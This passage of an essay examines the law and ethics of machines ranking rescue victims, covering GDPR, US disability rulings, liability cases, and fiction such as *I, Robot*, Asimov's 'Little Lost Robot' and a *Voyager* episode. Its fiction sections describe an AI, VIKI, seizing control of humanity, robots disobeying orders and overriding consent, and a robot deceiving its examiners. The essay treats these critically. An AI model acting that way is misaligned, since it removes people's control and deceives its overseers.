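Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The exceptions are narrower for health data, which a fully automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The GDPR separately allows anyone to process health data to protect the life of a person who cannot consent, but this is not one of the exceptions for automated decisions. A robot may therefore measure an unconscious man's pulse to help him. If it uses the reading to decide by itself that he should wait, the service probably needs a specific law that allows this, and Germany's difficulties suggest that such a law is hard to pass.

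When an automated decision rests on consent or a contract, the person also has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Spooner did express his point of view, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to give it any particular weight, and a right to contest the decision would have been of little use to him while his car was sinking.

### American civil rights law

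Under US federal disability law, hospitals and state programmes that receive federal money may not discriminate against disabled people. In March 2020 disability groups began complaining about state plans for rationing ventilators, and the Office for Civil Rights at the federal health department announced that an emergency did not suspend these laws. It then negotiated changes to several states' plans.

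| State | Resolved in 2020 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | April | Withdrew a 2010 plan that listed severe intellectual disability and advanced dementia as possible reasons to deny a ventilator |
| Pennsylvania | April | Stopped automatically lowering the priority of people with particular disabilities |
| Tennessee | June | Stopped counting how much equipment or time a disabled or older patient might need, and allowed adjustments to survival scores |
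| Utah | August | Replaced long-term life expectancy with short-term survival |

Tennessee's changes matter most for autonomous systems. Under them, a hospital may not penalise a disabled patient for needing a ventilator longer. Much the same issue arises when a rescue robot needs longer to free a wheelchair user from an adapted car. If a court extended the principle to rescue, using a robot that simply maximised expected lives saved could be unlawful. The adjustments to scores address a different problem, which is that a disability such as cerebral palsy might add points to a patient's SOFA score.

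The office's approach ended up similar to section 5c. Both allowed doctors to rank patients by their individual chance of short-term survival, but not by long-term life expectancy or assumptions about particular disabilities. The American changes came from negotiated settlements, so no court tested the limits of the law.

A 2024 federal rule dealt with software more directly. From May 2025, it required hospitals and other federally funded health providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule covers simple scores and flowcharts as well as AI. It does not ban those inputs, so a hospital could keep age in a survival model if it could show that this was not discriminatory.

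### Who answers for a ranking?

An emergency service can be liable for a delay, but courts are wary of second-guessing its priorities. In the English case *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance took about 40 minutes to reach a woman with severe asthma, who stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the ambulance service liable because it had accepted the call and had no good reason for the delay. The judges stressed that no other patient had been competing for the ambulance, and the case might have been decided differently if the crew had been helping someone else. A service that sent its robot to Spooner could argue that it was helping someone else, but its defence would be weaker if it had bought software that it never tested, or ignored warnings that the scores were wrong.

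The maker of an emergency system can be liable under a new EU directive on product liability, which covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when it is likely to be true. A program that consistently underestimated trapped children's chances of survival could well be defective. It would be much harder to show a defect in a program that estimated those chances correctly and still ranked Sarah last, because it would have done what the buyer wanted. The Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs claims that an operator was negligent.

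German criminal law generally accepts that someone who has two equal duties to rescue, and can fulfil only one, commits no crime by choosing either. This protects a doctor who gives the last free bed to one of two patients. Taking a bed from a patient who is already using it carries more legal risk, and scholars disagree about whether it can be justified. Heuking adds that without section 5c, a doctor can face criminal charges for falling below professional standards even if they decided according to the patients' survival chances. A medic who relies on a score should therefore be able to explain why it was reasonable to trust the score for that patient. This may be impossible if the screen shows only the single confidence figure that Longo warned about.

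A claim can fail because the victim's chance of survival was too low, even when someone was clearly at fault. English courts normally require proof that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a man's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords because he would probably not have survived ten years even with prompt treatment. On the film's figures, Sarah's family would fail for the same reason, and so would Spooner's if the robot had gone to save her instead. A faulty ranking could pass over everyone with less than an even chance of survival, and none of their families could prove that it caused a death.

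Some American states instead compensate people for the chance they lost. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington's highest court allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. Courts that follow this approach often award a share of the full damages equal to the lost chance, which for Sarah would be about 11%. Her family would still have to show that the robot should have gone to her, and the choice to help the person with four times her chance of survival would be easy to defend.

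Spooner might have the stronger case, even though he lived, because a claim for battery doesn't require proof of a lost chance of survival. A Canadian patient won 20,000 dollars from a doctor who saved her life by giving her blood despite her signed card refusing it. Spooner would have to persuade a court that "save her!" was also a refusal to be rescued himself.

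## How do films and stories portray robot rescue decisions?

In *I, Robot*, Spooner comes to distrust every robot rather than going to court, and the plot largely proves him right. Mind Matters' *I, Robot Review, Part 2* recounts that he describes the crash to the robot expert Susan Calvin after she realises that part of his body is robotic. By then, truckloads of robots have attacked him on the road, and his colleagues don't believe it. VIKI, a computer at the company that makes the robots, is behind the attack. It interprets the First Law as protecting humanity as a whole and concludes that people are on course to destroy themselves. It therefore sends robots to take control of them, on the grounds that "some humans must be sacrificed".

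### From one rescue to a machine that rules

In *I, Robot*, a robot at a car crash leaves a girl to drown because someone else has better odds of survival. The scene prepares the audience for VIKI, a computer that later takes away everyone's freedom because it calculates that humanity will survive that way. The film suggests that accepting the first calculation leads toward accepting the second.

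A rescue service can rank people by their chance of survival and still forbid its machines to harm or confine anyone. The robot in the river had to leave someone, and Sarah was no worse off than if it had never passed by. VIKI, by contrast, uses force on people who are in no immediate danger and have not asked for help.

Grau thinks VIKI, the computer in *I, Robot*, is a good utilitarian. The film gives no reason to doubt VIKI's forecast, and Grau sees no sign that its robots use more force than they need, though this seems to overlook their attacks on Spooner. Viewers still side with Spooner, and Grau thinks this is because utilitarians let gains for some people make up for harm to others. For example, a utilitarian surgeon might kill one healthy, lonely person and use the organs to save five patients. Rawls objected that this ignores the separateness of persons, because it treats many people's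 gains and losses as though they all belonged to one person. Since the objection concerns the people a robot affects, Grau argues that no change to the robot's nature can answer it.

Grau concludes that robots should not act as utilitarians towards humans, although they could do so towards one another if they lacked individual identities. A rescue fleet could then sacrifice one drone to keep two others searching. The objection to utilitarian robots is much stronger against VIKI than against the robot in the river, which did not use Sarah to save Spooner.

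Both machines do override people's stated wishes. Grau accepts that people may justly resent being forced for their own good, but suggests that much of this resentment arises because those who force them often don't have their best interests in mind. Spooner's case points the other way, since the robot served his interests well by saving his life and he still resents it. His resentment doesn't prove that the robot wronged him, but his complaint cannot be that it misjudged what was good for him.

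### Would a human have known?

Spooner says that Sarah was "somebody's baby" and that a human would have known that 11% was enough. Grau is not sure this makes sense, but offers two readings. The first is that the robot may have calculated badly, because Sarah had a longer life ahead of her, probably with more joy in it, and more people to miss her than Spooner, a grumpy detective with few friends. Grau compares this to poker, where a big enough pot justifies betting on a poor hand. Grau considers this reading a stretch, because saving Sarah would have to be worth about four times as much as saving Spooner to make up for her lower odds.

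Grau thinks it more likely that Spooner objects to any calculation at all. Near the end of the film, the robot Sonny is about to help him defeat VIKI when Spooner orders it to save Calvin instead. He wants Sonny to rescue someone he cares about without considering the rest of humanity. His order does no harm in the end, because Calvin survives and VIKI is still defeated. If saving her had left VIKI in charge, the audience might have wanted Sonny to give some weight to the consequences for everyone else.

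Grau connects this scene with Williams's "one thought too many" objection. But Grau doubts that the objection applies to robots, since designers can build them without the attachments that make up a human life. Grau adds that it might be wrong to give a robot such attachments and then require it to suppress them.

Spooner's factual claim is also doubtful. Trained rescuers routinely pass over people with poor chances when others need help. An untrained diver might well have gone to Sarah, but without knowing the odds, having seen only a child and a man shouting for someone to save her. Choosing Sarah on that basis would not show better moral judgment than the robot's. The diver would, however, have taken Spooner's shout into account. Spooner would have a stronger complaint if he objected that the robot ignored it, because "11% is enough" is only a reason to try to save Sarah, not a reason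 to save her first.

### The First Law's duty to rescue

Asimov's First Law partly supports Spooner. Its ban on harm through inaction sets no minimum chance of success, so an 11% chance is enough to require an attempt. But a 45% chance also requires one, and the law has no rule for choosing between two people. In "Escape!", a story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), the collection that gave the film its title, Susan Calvin explains that a mild dilemma disorders half of a robot's relays and a severe one burns out its brain.

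"Little Lost Robot", from the same collection, shows what such a strict duty would mean for people who don't want rescuing. Technicians at a space research base sometimes have to work briefly in weak gamma radiation. They can stay for half an hour without harm, but the nearest robot rushes in to drag them out, even though the radiation can destroy its brain. When the staff explain that the technicians are safe, the robots answer that someone might forget the time and stay for an hour. The robots go in even when strictly ordered to keep out, because the First Law takes priority over obeying orders.

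The technicians understand the risk and have chosen to take it, so their refusal is about as valid as a refusal can be. Rescue would bring them almost no benefit, and nobody else is waiting for help. The robots still overrule them, because the First Law requires robots to prevent any possible harm, even when people consent to the risk. This makes the story a clearer warning against forced rescue than the crash, in which the robot at least saved a man who would probably have died.

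The base solves its problem by ordering a few robots with a shorter First Law: "No robot may harm a human being." These robots have no duty to prevent harm. Calvin points out that one of them could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then decide to let the falling weight kill him.

One of these robots, Nestor 10, hides among 62 ordinary robots of the same model, and Calvin tries to identify it by its failure to rescue. A weight falls towards a man in a chair, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. All 63 robots jump forward, including Nestor 10, which is pretending to be an ordinary robot. Calvin then tells them that electric cables in front of the man will kill any robot that touches them. She expects the ordinary robots to come anyway, since the First Law outranks self-preservation, but none of them moves. One explains that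 it would die without saving the man, but if it stayed alive it might save someone else later.

The robots were right that even a strict duty cannot require an attempt with no chance of success. But they had only Calvin's word that the cables were deadly, and she had lied. The current would have cut out when a robot stepped on them. The robots had also shared the argument the night before, so all the ordinary ones made the same mistake at once. A rescue service that ran one survival model on every machine would have a similar weakness, since a second robot would repeat the first one's error.

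In the last test, Calvin sits in the chair herself. Her colleague Peter Bogert has warned each robot that deadly gamma rays will lie between it and the person in danger. The rays are really harmless infrared, but only Nestor 10 has the training to tell the difference. Although it has no duty to save Calvin, it starts towards her because it expects the other robots to do the same. They stay where they are because they believe the rays are deadly.

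### A First Law robot in the laboratory

The small Bristol robot that dithered beside a hole followed a rule much like the First Law. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) explain that every half-second a program simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger of each to the robot and to a second robot that stood in for a human. Their example scores four moves for danger, with 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

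| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human, and if every move is equally safe for the human, it chooses the one that is safest for itself. Here it moves ahead and to the right, where it may bump into the human but prevents the fall. The rule accepts a small injury to prevent a large one, which the First Law's wording does not clearly allow. The robot would also block someone who intended to climb into the hole. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) lists some of what this robot and a later humanoid version measured, such as how close each human was to danger and how close the robot was to its goal. None of the listed measures covers what the human wants.

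In the 33 trials with two stand-ins, which started at equal distances from the hole, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. When it saved neither, the robot had no basis in its program for choosing between them, so it tried to reach both at once and missed both. The program also started afresh every half-second, so the robot could abandon a rescue partway through.

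The robot's successes depended on luck. The stand-ins never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment, so the program sometimes detected danger to one first, and the robot set off before the other could distract it. It saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins. If it had always picked one and stuck with it, it would presumably have saved at least 33.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing but declined because such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. Leaving it out is reasonable in a laboratory, but in a rescue service it would itself be a choice, and a worse one than tossing a coin.

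The First Law is equally compatible with minimising the total danger and with minimising the danger to whoever is worst off. Suppose that death counts as 10 and the robot multiplies this by each person's chance of dying to get a danger score. If it goes to Spooner, his score is 5.5 and Sarah's is 10, a total of 15.5. If it goes to Sarah, his score is 10 and hers is 8.9, a total of 18.9. A robot that minimises the total goes to Spooner. A robot that minimises the danger to whoever is worst off has no preference, because the highest score is 10 either way, and it might dither as the Bristol robot did.

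Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the system so that software could check every possible run in a simplified world of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They proved that if the robot knew someone was in danger and had a clear path to them, that person never fell in. They could not prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes blocked the robot's path. Only one of the two humans ever fell, an unintended ranking that came from the robot's route. The program treated both humans alike, but the robot's first move always took it to the far corner, near its goal, which put the hole between it and that human.

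Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes the Bristol robot's ethics as consequentialist, and explains that engineers can estimate consequences by simulation but would find duties or virtues much harder to program. Rescue machines might come to choose the way the film's robot does because that method is the easiest to build, even if their designers are not utilitarians.

### A doctor who saved his friend

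In "Latent Image", a 1999 episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, the ship's Doctor must choose which of two patients to save. He is an emergency medical program that appears as a hologram of a man. DeCandido's *Latent Image* (2021), a review of the episode, explains that an alien weapon injures two junior officers, Harry Kim and Ahni Jetal, equally badly, and the Doctor has time to operate on only one. He chooses Kim, and Jetal dies.

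He then breaks down because he realises he chose Kim partly out of friendship. Captain Janeway has his memories of Jetal erased, but 18 months later he finds traces of the surgery on Kim and uncovers the truth. He starts to break down again, and this time Janeway eventually lets him work through it while the crew keep him company. After two weeks he seems no closer to an answer.

If the patients' chances were equal, the Doctor did not lower the expected number of survivors by choosing his friend Kim. But a coin toss would have given Jetal a 50% chance of an operation, and she had no chance because he chose by friendship. If he settled every tie this way, the people he knew least would always lose. That is a good reason for him to be troubled, even though Kim would have died if the Doctor had saved Jetal instead.

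Commenters on the review ask why an emergency program had no random tie-break. One suggests that Kim mattered more to the ship, but DeCandido replies that both were ensigns and probably about equally important. Another argues that the Doctor must have had triage rules, and that he breaks down because he thinks he can no longer apply them objectively. A random draw would not completely solve that problem, because the Doctor first has to judge that two patients are equal, and his fondness for Kim could make Kim's chances look slightly better than they are.

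Spooner blames a robot for having no feelings, while the Doctor is horrified that his feelings affected his choice. Grau suggests that designers leave out such attachments, which would avoid the Doctor's problem, but the Doctor's designers had not planned for them either. They meant him to stand in occasionally for a human doctor, and he made friends because the crew needed him full-time.

Janeway's solution also hid the favouritism from the Doctor, the only person who could have corrected it. A fan on TV Tropes' *Headscratchers* asks why the crew did not instead change his memory so that he believed he had a good reason for choosing Kim. Such a change would amount to falsifying the log in a real rescue service.

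### What the stories leave out

Most of these machines have better information than a real one could. The film's robot gives two survival chances with no margin of error, and the Doctor's patients are exactly equal. Even the Bristol robot located the hole and the stand-ins using an external tracking system, whereas robots at the DARPA challenge struggled to tell whether a casualty was bleeding. More realistically, the robots in "Little Lost Robot" fail to act because they have been told something false.

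The machines in these stories also choose alone. No dispatcher tells the robot in the river where to go, and the Doctor has an assistant but no second physician to consult. In current triage systems, medics decide whom to treat, so a hurried medic is likelier to trust a wrong triage colour on a screen than a computer is to try to take over the world.

The film also doesn't show anyone agreeing on a rule before the crash. Spooner blames the robot, but people at the company must have decided that it should compare odds and ignore a man who shouts "save her". If they had published that rule, he could have objected to it before the crash. In "Little Lost Robot", people do choose a rule, but in secret. The government demands robots with a weaker First Law, and the manufacturer supplies them without consulting Calvin, its chief psychologist. When one goes missing, the general in charge halts all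 work at the base to look for it, because he is afraid the public will find out that such robots exist.
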